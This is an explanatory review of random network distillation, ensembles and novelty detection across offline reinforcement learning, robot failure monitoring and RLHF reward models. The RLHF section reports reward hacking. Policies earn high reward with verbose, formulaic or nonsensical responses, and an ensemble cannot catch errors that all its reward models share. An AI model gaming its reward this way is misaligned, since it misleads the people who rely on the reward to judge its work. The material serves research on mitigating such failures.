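Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, trace RND's weaknesses to *bonus inconsistency*. Before training, all inputs are equally unfamiliar, but random initial weights give some much higher scores than others. After training, the scores should reflect how often each input occurred, but RND can give common and rare inputs similar scores. The second problem directly affects detectors. The first can affect them too, because an input that starts with a low score may keep it if training never covers anything similar.

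Distributional RND (DRND) uses several fixed random targets, ten in the main experiments. Each time an input occurs in training, the algorithm picks one target at random and the predictor learns from its output. An ideal predictor's output $f(x)$ is then the average of all the outputs drawn so far. One part of the DRND score is the squared distance between $f(x)$ and the mean of the targets, $\mu(x)$. The other part is the square root of

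$$\frac{f(x)^2-\mu(x)^2}{B(x)-\mu(x)^2}$$

where $B(x)$ is the mean of the targets' squared outputs. On average, this fraction equals $1/n$ after $n$ occurrences, so its square root approximates the count-based bonus $1/\sqrt n$.

For example, suppose two targets output 1 and −1 for some input. Then $\mu=0$, $B=1$ and the fraction is $f^2$. After four occurrences with draws of 1, 1, −1 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.25, which is one over the number of occurrences. But there is a 3/8 chance that the four draws split evenly, which makes the average and the fraction 0, as if the input had occurred infinitely many times. DRND's networks have 32 outputs in the offline experiments, which should average out most of these chance errors.

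Like Fang and colleagues' method, DRND cannot guarantee a high score for an input that never occurred in training. If the predictor outputs the mean of the targets for an unrecorded action, both parts of the score are zero.

In a small two-dimensional test, DRND's scores were more even than RND's before training and closer to $1/\sqrt n$ afterwards. Yang and colleagues then replaced RND with DRND in SAC-RND, keeping FiLM. The table compares average D4RL scores. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze by combining parts of recorded runs.

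| Method | What it penalises | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | High values outside the data | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| SAC-RND, original results | RND error | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| SAC-RND, later results | RND error | 82.6 | 60.9 |
| SAC-DRND | DRND score | 86.0 | 76.0 |
| ReBRAC | Distance from the recorded action | 81.2 | 76.8 |

The later SAC-RND results come from a 2023 paper by the same four researchers who introduced the method. The original results used four runs per dataset, while Yang and colleagues' comparison uses ten, so some of the original performance may have been luck. Different dataset versions may also have contributed to the difference on AntMaze. SAC-DRND's scores varied less. On the maze dataset where SAC-RND varied so much, SAC-RND scored 38.5 with a standard deviation of 29.4 in the later results, compared with 86.2 and 5.4 for SAC-DRND.

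ReBRAC has no novelty network, yet it matched SAC-DRND on AntMaze and nearly matched SAC-RND's later results on locomotion. Staying close to the recorded actions can be enough to get good returns on D4RL, so good returns are weak evidence that a method detects unfamiliar actions accurately.

### Why ensemble members need their own targets

An agent can also use an ensemble to penalize actions, valuing each action at the mean of the members' Q-values minus some multiple of their standard deviation. This lowers the value of actions on which the members disagree. Many algorithms also use this pessimistic value as a shared training target for every member. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that sharing the target can make the estimates too optimistic.

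The problem comes from generalisation, because lowering a network's target for one state–action pair can raise its output for another. Suppose pair A has a penalty of 1 and pair B has a penalty of 4, and the network raises A's value by half of any reduction in the target for a transition into B. With $\gamma=0.9$, B's penalty lowers that target by 3.6, which raises A's value by 1.8. Subtracting A's own penalty of 1 leaves its value 0.8 too high.

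If each member instead learns from its own target, the members' errors pass back separately, and the agent calculates the standard deviation only at the end. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so this penalty never becomes a bonus. In simulations with simple linear models, shared targets produced an optimistic value for at least one pair in 221 of 1,000 runs.

The same arithmetic could in principle affect an RND penalty, because the penalty also enters the targets before the network generalises from them. Ghasemipour and colleagues studied only ensembles, so how often this happens with RND is unknown.

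The paper's method, MSG, gives each ensemble member its own network and target. With 64 members, it scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two largest AntMaze datasets, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method. With four members, it scored 46.8 and 58.2, so ensemble size mattered there. On locomotion tasks, going from four members to 64 made no noticeable difference. Versions with shared targets failed completely on the medium and large mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

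MSG averages 83.6 over all six AntMaze datasets and SAC-RND averages 76.6, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because MSG used an earlier version of the datasets. Nikulin and colleagues avoided that version because of faults such as the robot teleporting between parts of the maze.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three ways of sharing weights between ensemble members, including bootstrapped DQN's design of several heads on a shared network. On AntMaze, all three failed with most settings. This fits the earlier evidence that shared layers make heads too similar. However, separate networks train much more slowly. With 64 separate networks, MSG trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network, while 64 heads on a shared network trained at 88% of that speed.

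MSG's penalty was usually four or eight standard deviations. If the members' Q-values were normally distributed and reflected the uncertainty accurately, two would cover most errors. The larger multiples suggest that the raw spread understates the risk, or at least that it is not a calibrated error bar. Disagreement was also insufficient on narrow datasets, such as those that contain only expert behaviour, where MSG needed an additional penalty on actions outside the data. Like the warehouse ensemble that trained only on successful deliveries, the ensemble had no examples of bad actions to show it what they lead to.

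### Where RND penalties stand in 2026

RND penalties are now an established alternative to large ensembles, and recent methods either build on them or try to replace them. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) applies RND to expert data that contains no rewards. It trains the predictor on pairs of consecutive states from this data, then uses the distillation error to compute rewards, which are lower when the policy moves in ways the expert did not. The policy depends even more on RND here, because no other reward can compensate for errors in the RND reward.

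*Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) starts with trained SAC-RND policies and uses a learned model of the environment to improve their actions while they run. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAC-RND and the CVAE method as very successful but replaces their prediction errors with approximate counts. Its method sorts state–action pairs into a learned set of discrete codes and bases the penalty on how often each code occurs.

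Other researchers question whether a penalty is necessary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that a penalty based on the variance of an ensemble of environment models can mix lack of data with randomness in the environment. Earlier papers interpreted the same penalty as a measure of one, the other or both. An agent with such a penalty may avoid a well-understood action just because its outcome varies.

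The newest RND variant is designed to penalize unfamiliar actions that earlier versions miss. Jeong and colleagues argue that these actions go unpenalized when the random target contains too few of the patterns that are hard for the predictor to learn, so they add more of these patterns using random cosine waves. They report improved performance on D4RL with this target.

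## Can random network distillation predict robot failures?

Many robots learn to copy recorded human demonstrations that contain no rewards, a method called *imitation learning*. The resulting policy can fail in situations the demonstrations did not cover. Several research groups have built monitors that warn of failure while such a policy runs, using RND as a component or as a baseline. RND alone warns early, but it also flags many runs that would have succeeded.

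### Warning of failure without examples of failure

The policies in these tests are *generative*. Each one takes the latest camera images and joint positions and draws a sequence of future actions at random from a learned distribution. The robot carries out the first few actions, and then the policy draws a new sequence.

Almost all demonstrations are successes, and a representative set of failures is hard to collect because causing failures on purpose can damage the robot and one policy can fail in many ways. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that has to put a square nut on a peg. In some runs it never picked up the nut, and in others it dropped the nut early or late, or left it tilted on the peg. A classifier trained only on failures where the nut was dropped may not recognise a tilted nut as a failure.

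A monitor can instead train only on successful runs and treat departures from them as signs of failure. This is OOD detection with a stricter test, because an alarm is correct only if the run then fails, whereas most benchmarks for reinforcement-learning agents count an alarm as correct if the environment has changed. If a robot has practised wiping up spills with white and grey towels and succeeds with a green one, an alarm about the green towel is false. The monitor can also miss a failure if the robot drops a familiar towel and nothing looks unusual.

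### How FIPER works

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, introduced FIPER, which combines RND with a second score:

1. Engineers record successful runs of the trained policy, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.
2. The policy's own image encoder, now frozen, helps turn each observation into an *embedding*, a list of 64 to 512 numbers from which the policy generates its actions.
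3. RND trains on these embeddings and supplies the novelty score.
4. While the robot works, FIPER adds up the novelty scores over a short window of recent steps.
5. At each step it also draws 30 to 256 action sequences from the policy, measures how scattered they are and adds up this second score over its own window.
6. It raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same step.

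Summing novelty scores over a window of steps filters out brief disturbances. Suppose the score is normally 1, and a passing shadow raises it to 4 for one step. A monitor that compares single scores with a threshold of 3 would raise an alarm. Over a window of five steps, the scores add up to 8, below a threshold of 10. Five steps in a row at 2.5 add up to 12.5 and trigger the alarm, although no single score exceeds 3. When Römer and colleagues used single scores instead of windows, the monitor flagged most of the successful runs.

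The second score measures entropy instead of variance because a competent policy may have several good plans. If half the sampled actions pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their variance is large even though either route works. FIPER divides the space of positions into cells and applies the vote entropy formula to the share of samples in each cell. Samples split evenly between two cells give an entropy of 1, however far apart the cells are. Samples spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells give 3, which suggests that the policy has no clear plan.

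### What RND adds to FIPER

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. They caused failures by changing details such as the size of the blocks, the shape of the T or the starting position of the rope. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, and the average alarm time for correctly flagged failures.

| Task | RND alone | Action entropy alone | FIPER |
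|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks into boxes (simulated) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object into place (simulated) | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average accuracy | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

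The best of four earlier monitors averaged 0.69. RND alone was the fastest of the three versions and the least accurate. On the T-shaped object, it raised alarms after 2% of the time limit with accuracy close to chance, so it was flagging successful and failed runs alike.

Adding RND to action entropy raised average accuracy by 0.04, and nearly all of this gain came from the chair task. That task had only 20 test runs, about seven of them failures, so missing one more failure would have lowered its accuracy by about 0.07. This is weak evidence that adding RND helps in general.

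Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds matters more. With the same type of threshold, raising an alarm when either score exceeded its threshold caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. FIPER's rule, which requires both, caught 91% of failures but still flagged 35% of successful runs.

An alarm at 30% of the time limit may not be a prediction, because a failed run usually continues until time runs out and the mistake that ruined it may have come before the alarm. The claim that FIPER needs no failure data also has an exception. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that gave each method the best mix of accuracy and speed, which can't be calculated without failed runs.

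### RND among nine scores

Before FIPER, Xu and colleagues compared nine scores within a framework called FAIL-Detect, using only successful runs for training. Their version of RND received the planned actions as well as the observation embeddings. They tested four tasks in simulation, with and without a sudden 10 cm rise of the camera, and two on real robots, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Each combination of setting and accuracy measure counts as one case.

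| Result | RND | logpZO |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, among the three most accurate | 10 of 16 cases | 11 of 16 cases |
| Simulation, most accurate | 2 cases | 9 or 10 cases (the paper gives both) |
| Simulation, among the three fastest | 3 of 8 settings | 7 of 8 settings |
| Real robots, among the three most accurate | 8 of 12 cases | 9 of 12 cases |
| Real robots, most accurate | 0 cases | 7 cases |

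logpZO is Xu and colleagues' own score. A network learns to transform familiar observations into standard Gaussian noise, and an observation that ends up unusually far from the centre of the noise counts as unfamiliar. RND came second overall in both simulation and the real-robot tests. A score picked at random would be among the top three of nine in about 5 of 16 cases, so RND's 10 is a respectable result, but such counts don't show how large the differences were.

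Xu and colleagues left out ensembles because they require a lot of computation and because an earlier comparison had favoured RND, so we can't tell from their ranking whether a bootstrapped ensemble would have done better. They also found that alarms from logpZO often coincided with visible mistakes, such as the nut slipping from the gripper. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from making things worse, but it comes too late to prevent the slip.

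### Comparison with monitors that train on failures

FIPER and FAIL-Detect train a separate monitor for each task. *Vision-language-action models* (VLAs) are robot policies that follow written instructions across many tasks, including new ones. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a monitor for VLAs that takes the activations in the policy's last layer as input and trains on both successful and failed runs. In a plot of these activations, failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region, which suggests a classifier could detect failures on a task it had never seen.

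Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, reached the same goal without using failed runs. They trained a linear function of a VLA's activations to estimate the fraction of the task remaining. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the estimate is 70%, the robot is behind, and the alarm score is the difference, 0.3.

Both papers use RND as a baseline. The table gives AUROCs for whole runs, except in the last column, where they measure how well the monitor distinguishes individual moments before a failure from those after it.

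| Monitor | *SAFE*, seen tasks | *SAFE*, unseen tasks | Bhardwaj and colleagues, simulation, all tasks | Same, unseen tasks | Same, real robot, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| SAFE, scoring each step separately | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| SAFE, with a memory of earlier steps | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
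| Progress Probe | – | – | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

In simulation, RND performed fairly close to the supervised monitors on familiar tasks but much worse than them on new ones. A new task is unfamiliar from the first step, even when the robot is doing it well, so a high novelty score is weak evidence of failure. logpZO had the same problem. FIPER's action entropy, which doesn't measure novelty, scored 0.84 on unseen tasks in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation.

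Training on labelled failures gave no such advantage on the real robot. RND and the simpler version of SAFE were about equal on unseen tasks, and neither was far above chance. The test had only 20 runs per task, and RND's AUROC ranged from 0.40 for stacking blocks to 0.83 for putting a knife in a bowl. The Progress Probe's lead suggests that what a monitor measures can matter more than whether it trains on failures.

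Some of SAFE's accuracy in simulation may also come from the length of the runs. Its simpler version adds up its outputs from the start of the run, so its score keeps rising. Römer and colleagues found that another monitor that keeps a running total recognised failures mainly because failed runs lasted longer.

Even monitors with high AUROCs caught few failures early. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, with thresholds that gave a false-alarm rate of 5%, the version of SAFE with a memory had caught 37% of failures by halfway through the episode, and the Progress Probe had caught 19%. This comparison did not include RND.

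### Setting a threshold with 99 successful runs

To turn any of these scores into an alarm, engineers can set the threshold by *conformal calibration*, which needs only successful runs. Suppose an engineer has 99 of them and wants at most 5% of future successful runs to trigger an alarm:

1. Take the highest score in each run.
2. Sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95 and use the 95th score as the threshold.

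Now the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In general, for $n$ runs and a target of $\delta$, the threshold is the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The 5% limit covers the whole run, however often the monitor checks the robot.

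The limit holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs. With a given set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs. With the ten that Römer and colleagues had for each real task, the threshold would have to be the 11th-lowest score, which doesn't exist.

Conformal calibration does not guarantee that a monitor will detect failures. A monitor that assigned each run a random number would also satisfy the 5% limit, but it would catch only about 5% of failures.

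A single threshold can be too high for parts of a task if scores normally rise and fall, for example when the gripper closes. Xu and colleagues therefore use a *conformal band*, which adds a margin to the average score of successful runs at each step. The band keeps the guarantee for whole runs. FIPER's headline results instead use a more sensitive threshold that treats each step separately and lacks this guarantee. With that threshold, FIPER flagged 35% of successful runs, although the targets ranged from 1% to 10%. With a conformal band, it flagged 16% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures, and its alarms came, on average, 47% of the way to the time limit.

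Even 16% is above the targets, probably partly because many of the test runs took place under changed conditions. Römer and colleagues trained RND on the same runs they used for calibration, which may also have contributed. Distillation errors tend to be lower on training data than on new runs, so this can make RND's threshold too low. They acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs, but report that reusing the training runs worked well.

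### When deployment no longer resembles calibration

The ranking argument holds only if the new run is *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning that its conditions don't make its score likely to be higher or lower than theirs. Suppose the threshold is 3, four of the 99 calibration runs scored above it, and another 30 scored between 2 and 3. If new lighting adds 1 to every score, about 34% of successful runs will trigger an alarm. A change that lowers the scores would keep false alarms rare but hide failures. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover runs with distribution shift, which the detector is meant to detect.

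Xu and colleagues saw this on real robots. They calibrated the scores on familiar scenes, then started the robot with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula nearby, or with a towel of a new colour. Most scores became less accurate, and in some cases the monitor flagged nearly every successful run. They point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and might deserve to count as failures. In simulation, the same kind of calibration still worked after the camera moved, so some shifts affect the scores less.

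They also tried calibrating on successful runs from each changed scene. This can restore the match, but only for changes that engineers know about and can reproduce safely.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise in *SAFECAST*. They ran the policy with distracting objects in the scene and with reworded instructions, then added these runs to SAFE's training data, its calibration data or both. The final tests used different and often larger changes. The table gives F1 scores for detecting failed runs.

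| Monitor | Simulation, π0 | Simulation, OpenVLA | Real robot, π0 | Real robot, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE, original runs only | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Changed runs added to calibration | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Changed runs added to training | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Changed runs added to both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

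On the real robot, the original SAFE had lower F1 scores than a monitor that flags every run. These scores are averages over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%, including settings few engineers would choose, but they are still poor. Adding changed runs to the calibration data alone raised F1 by at most 0.04. Adding them to the training data usually helped more, so the main problem was probably SAFE's underlying score, which had become worse at separating failures from successes, rather than the threshold.

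Rajaprakash and colleagues did not test RND, but the ranking argument applies to every score. They say their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may do worse on changes unlike those they added.

### How the choice of input affects detection

RND can only detect differences that appear in its input. The original Atari version received normalised pixels, so a dimmer lamp, which changes thousands of pixels, could raise its prediction error more than a few spilled coffee beans. Policy embeddings discard much of this detail and keep what helped the policy imitate people. Römer and colleagues therefore argue that unusual embeddings are better signs of failure than unusual images, and that RND can learn the embeddings from fewer runs.

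Like an ensemble with shared layers, RND misses any change that the encoder has learned to ignore, such as a lowered table if the table never moved during training.

General-purpose features come from networks such as DINO, which are trained on large collections of unlabelled images. These features can reflect changes that the policy's encoder discards, but they can also reflect irrelevant changes, such as a new poster on the wall.

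Bhardwaj and colleagues compared features while keeping the monitor's design fixed. A Progress Probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the VLA's activations, compared with 0.88 on activations from the vision-language model that the VLA is built on. Training on robot actions apparently made the features more informative about failure. The result may not carry over to RND, which measures novelty instead of progress.

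RND's results also varied with the policy. In *SAFE*, its AUROC on unseen tasks from the same benchmark was 0.82 with features from π0-FAST but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, with features from OpenVLA. The features may explain part of this difference, but the two policies may also fail in different ways. The SAFE detector did worse with OpenVLA too.

Adding information to the input does not ensure that the score depends on it. Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. In the towel task, most of the 4,176 numbers in each observation described images.

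Some causes of failure do not show up in any camera-based input at first. In the pretzel task, Römer and colleagues sometimes rotated the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The difference became visible only several steps later, when the robot put down one end of the rope and it sprang back.

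## Do these signals work in language-model training?

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each *token* (a word or part of a word) is an action. The reward usually comes only at the end of a response. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model $r$ learns to score the preferred ones higher. For a prompt $x$, its predicted probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

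$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

so a lead of one point means 73%. Training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. For maths problems, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead by comparing the final answer with the known one.

RLHF creates its own distribution shift. The reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, and training then moves the language model towards responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward model's accuracy on the original responses does not guarantee accuracy on the new ones. Typical failures are repetitive, verbose or stylistically exaggerated responses that score well but that people rate poorly.

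### Choosing which responses to compare

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for exploration, using an ensemble to choose which responses to show a rater. The ensemble was ten small reward heads on the frozen features of Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Nano wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt. The algorithm drew a head at random and took the response that head scored highest, then kept drawing heads until one gave a different response the highest score. With this method, called double Thompson sampling, the rater compares two responses that each have some chance of being the best.

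Double Thompson sampling needed only about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that ordinary sampling reached after 30,000. The best method that used a single reward model also fell well short of double Thompson sampling. Another method used the same kind of ensemble but chose the pair of responses on which the heads disagreed most. It did well early but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept gathering information about clearly poor responses.

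A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the rater. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 100 responses, and did not train the language model itself.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the language model too. They used a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma and 100 reward heads with prior functions, and asked the simulated rater about the pair of responses on which the heads' predicted preferences varied most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, whereas standard RLHF collected all its comparisons before training the language model. A version with continual updates but no ensemble also did much better than standard RLHF. The paper's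 figure of a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

One of its examples is a question about the tone of a text. Before any feedback, the heads disagreed least about the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral". The heads had not yet learned anything about preferences, so this difference must have come from the language model's features. As with the robot monitors, a detector's accuracy would therefore depend on those features.

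### Bonuses for solving problems

When an automatic checker provides the reward, the usual difficulty is that the model settles on a few familiar ways of solving problems or gets no reward on hard ones. Several groups have tried to fix this with exploration bonuses.

*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives PPO up to 16 value heads on a shared language model, each trained on a random half of the data. The exploration bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' value estimates, capped so that it doesn't dominate the reward.

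*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied RND to complete responses after scoring every partial response had worked badly. Five responses of 253 to 701 tokens contain 2,434 partial responses, and the short ones dominate because every response begins with them. Only wrong answers receive the RND bonus, so the model still gets some guidance on problems where every attempt fails.

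In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) applied RND to the language model's internal activations, averaged over the response. They gave the bonus only to correct answers, because a bonus for all answers let the model earn reward with novel nonsense.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without the bonus.

| Work | Signal | Model | Task | Without | With |
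|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 16 value heads | Qwen3-4B-Base | Four maths benchmarks, average | 46.5 | 48.6 |
| Gao and colleagues | RND | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K (school maths) | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Gao and colleagues | RND | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown-4 (reach a target number) | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | RND | Qwen2.5-3B | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| Punjwani and Goldblum | RND | Qwen3-1.7B | Five maths benchmarks, average | 45.6 | 45.1 |

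The gain from value heads is small, and it may not all come from exploration. Dai and colleagues also average the heads' estimates when they update the policy, which could help even without a bonus. Resampling made almost no difference, as in the Atari experiments. With 16 heads, training every head on all the data gave a score of 48.4. A simpler bonus, for responses the model had given a low probability, needed no ensemble and raised the average score of a different baseline from 48.2 to 50.6.

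Gao and colleagues report larger gains on harder tasks. Their headline 22% improvement on AIME 2024 is relative and amounts to two more correct answers on a 30-problem test. The gain on Countdown-4 is better supported, although accuracy varied by about five percentage points between runs. Their RND networks have a single output, which makes misleadingly low scores more likely. That would be a serious fault in a detector, but the bonus evidently still helped.

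Punjwani and Goldblum found that adding RND directly to the reward made the model slightly worse at maths. It also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions below their level before training. The reward covers only maths, so training can't correct damage to other abilities. Gao and colleagues tested only maths and number puzzles, where such damage might not show. The two papers used different models and gave the bonus to opposite kinds of answer, so it is unclear why only Gao and colleagues found gains.

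Punjwani and Goldblum then gave the bonus only to a separate explorer model. They kept its short, correct solutions, trained a student model on at most 500 of them per round, and continued the student's training without a bonus. After several rounds, the student reached 51.8, compared with 45.6 for ordinary training with the same number of reinforcement-learning updates. Two other novelty measures worked nearly as well as RND, so the benefit does not depend on RND.

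### Lowering the reward where reward models disagree

For safety, developers can use disagreement in the opposite way, as offline agents do with unfamiliar actions. If several reward models disagree about a response, it may lie outside their competence, so training should give it less reward. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested a similar rule that subtracts the standard deviation:

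$$\tilde r=\bar r-\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_K)$$

Here is an invented example with five reward models and $\lambda=1$. The last column is the score that a careful person would give.

| Response | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Penalised reward | Deserved score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Off-topic | 2, 2, 6, 10, 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1 |
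| Long, confident and wrong | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 1 |

The average alone ranks the off-topic response above the correct one. The penalty reverses this, because the members disagree about the off-topic response. But the long, wrong response still gets the highest reward, because all five members overrate it. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, since the long response's scores are no more spread out than the correct response's. Eisenstein and colleagues show real cases of both kinds of error, including a wordy reply that didn't answer the question but got a positive score from every member.

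Reward models can also disagree simply because human comparisons determine only the difference between two scores. One model may score a pair of responses 1 and 0 while another scores them 11 and 10. Both predict the same preference, but the standard deviation of their scores for each response is 5. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero. Without such a step, the disagreement penalty may have little to do with how unfamiliar a response is.

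### Why reward models make the same mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch on general text, each with a different random seed, to find out where diversity comes from. They then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons.

When one reward model selected the best of several responses, reward models built on other pretrained models rated those responses much lower than it did, while those built on the same pretrained model also overrated them. This gap remained at every model size tested, up to three billion parameters. During RLHF on a summarisation task, the reward models' rankings agreed less and less, especially when the models were built on different pretrained models, so disagreement gives some information about the distribution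 shift.

Reward models built on one pretrained model probably share errors because they start with the same features. Suppose those features represent length and confident tone clearly but factual accuracy only faintly. If people usually preferred longer and more confident answers in the training comparisons, every reward model in the ensemble can fit the data by rewarding length and confidence. Using a different random seed for the last stage of training does little to prevent this.

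Ensembles of five reward models built from different pretrained models outperformed ensembles built from the same pretrained model, and both kinds outperformed individual reward models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and an assistant trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Using different random seeds cannot remove a bias that all the members learn from the same human comparisons.

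We can write the score from member $k$ as

$$r_k(y)=r^*(y)+b(y)+e_k(y)$$

where $r^*$ is the deserved score, $b$ is the error that all members share and $e_k$ is the member's own error. The shared error is the same for every member, so it has no effect on their disagreement. Suppose $b$ typically has a size of 3 and each $e_k$ a size of 1. The members' spread suggests an error of about 1, but the average of five members is typically wrong by 3.03. With 100 members, it is still wrong by 3.00.

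More elaborate ways of combining the scores have the same limit. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three of Coste and colleagues' rules are limits or approximations of one formula,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

where the expectation is over the members' scores and $\beta$ is the weight on the usual penalty for moving away from the starting language model. A large $\beta$ gives the average and a small one the lowest score. With $\beta=2$, the three responses in the table get 4.9, 3.7 and 7.9. If every member overrates a response by 3 points, the result also rises by exactly 3, whatever the value of $\beta$.

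### What later work adds

The evidence on whether disagreement predicts error is mixed. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that the uncertainty of an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to its error. Using that uncertainty to choose comparisons worked no better than choosing at random. They attributed this partly to the members sharing a pretrained model. The success of Dwaracherla and colleagues, whose heads also shared a pretrained model, seems to conflict with this, but their best method looked for responses that might be the best. They too found that seeking maximum disagreement did worse in the long run.

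Recent ensembles often still have this weakness. *Pessimism's Paradox* uses three reward models built on Qwen3-1.7B, each trained on its own resample of the data, to supply both the reward and the uncertainty signal. If all three overrate a response, the reward is too high but the uncertainty signal stays low.

One reason to share a pretrained model is to save memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles need extra amounts of both and looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Ensembles need less of both when their members share most of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of ways to share it, in which small trainable additions to the network for each member protected better against reward hacking than separate linear heads did. This fits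 the earlier evidence that heads on shared features become too similar.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also lowers the reward where human annotators disagree. This could penalize some responses that all the reward models overrate, if annotators disagree about them. But people also disagree about matters of taste, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. When given the same comparison twice, the simulated rater in Dwaracherla and colleagues gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average, so such a penalty could lower the reward for many ordinary responses.

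Using reward models from different developers might reduce shared errors further, but probably would not remove them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, share a base architecture, or are more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. These were not reward models, but a reward model built on a language model could inherit its misconceptions.

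### No direct test of RND as a detector

No published work appears to test RND directly as a shift detector for language models. Gao and colleagues, and Punjwani and Goldblum, measured whether RND's bonus improved training, but not whether its prediction error separated familiar responses from unfamiliar ones.

The closest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who compared how much their value heads disagreed on the training problems, on new competition maths problems from AMC23, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The heads disagreed least on the training problems. This is the right direction for a detector, but the comparison doesn't include an AUROC or false-alarm rate. Disagreement was higher even on AMC23, which Dai and colleagues count as the same domain as the training problems, so an alarm might flag ordinary new maths questions.

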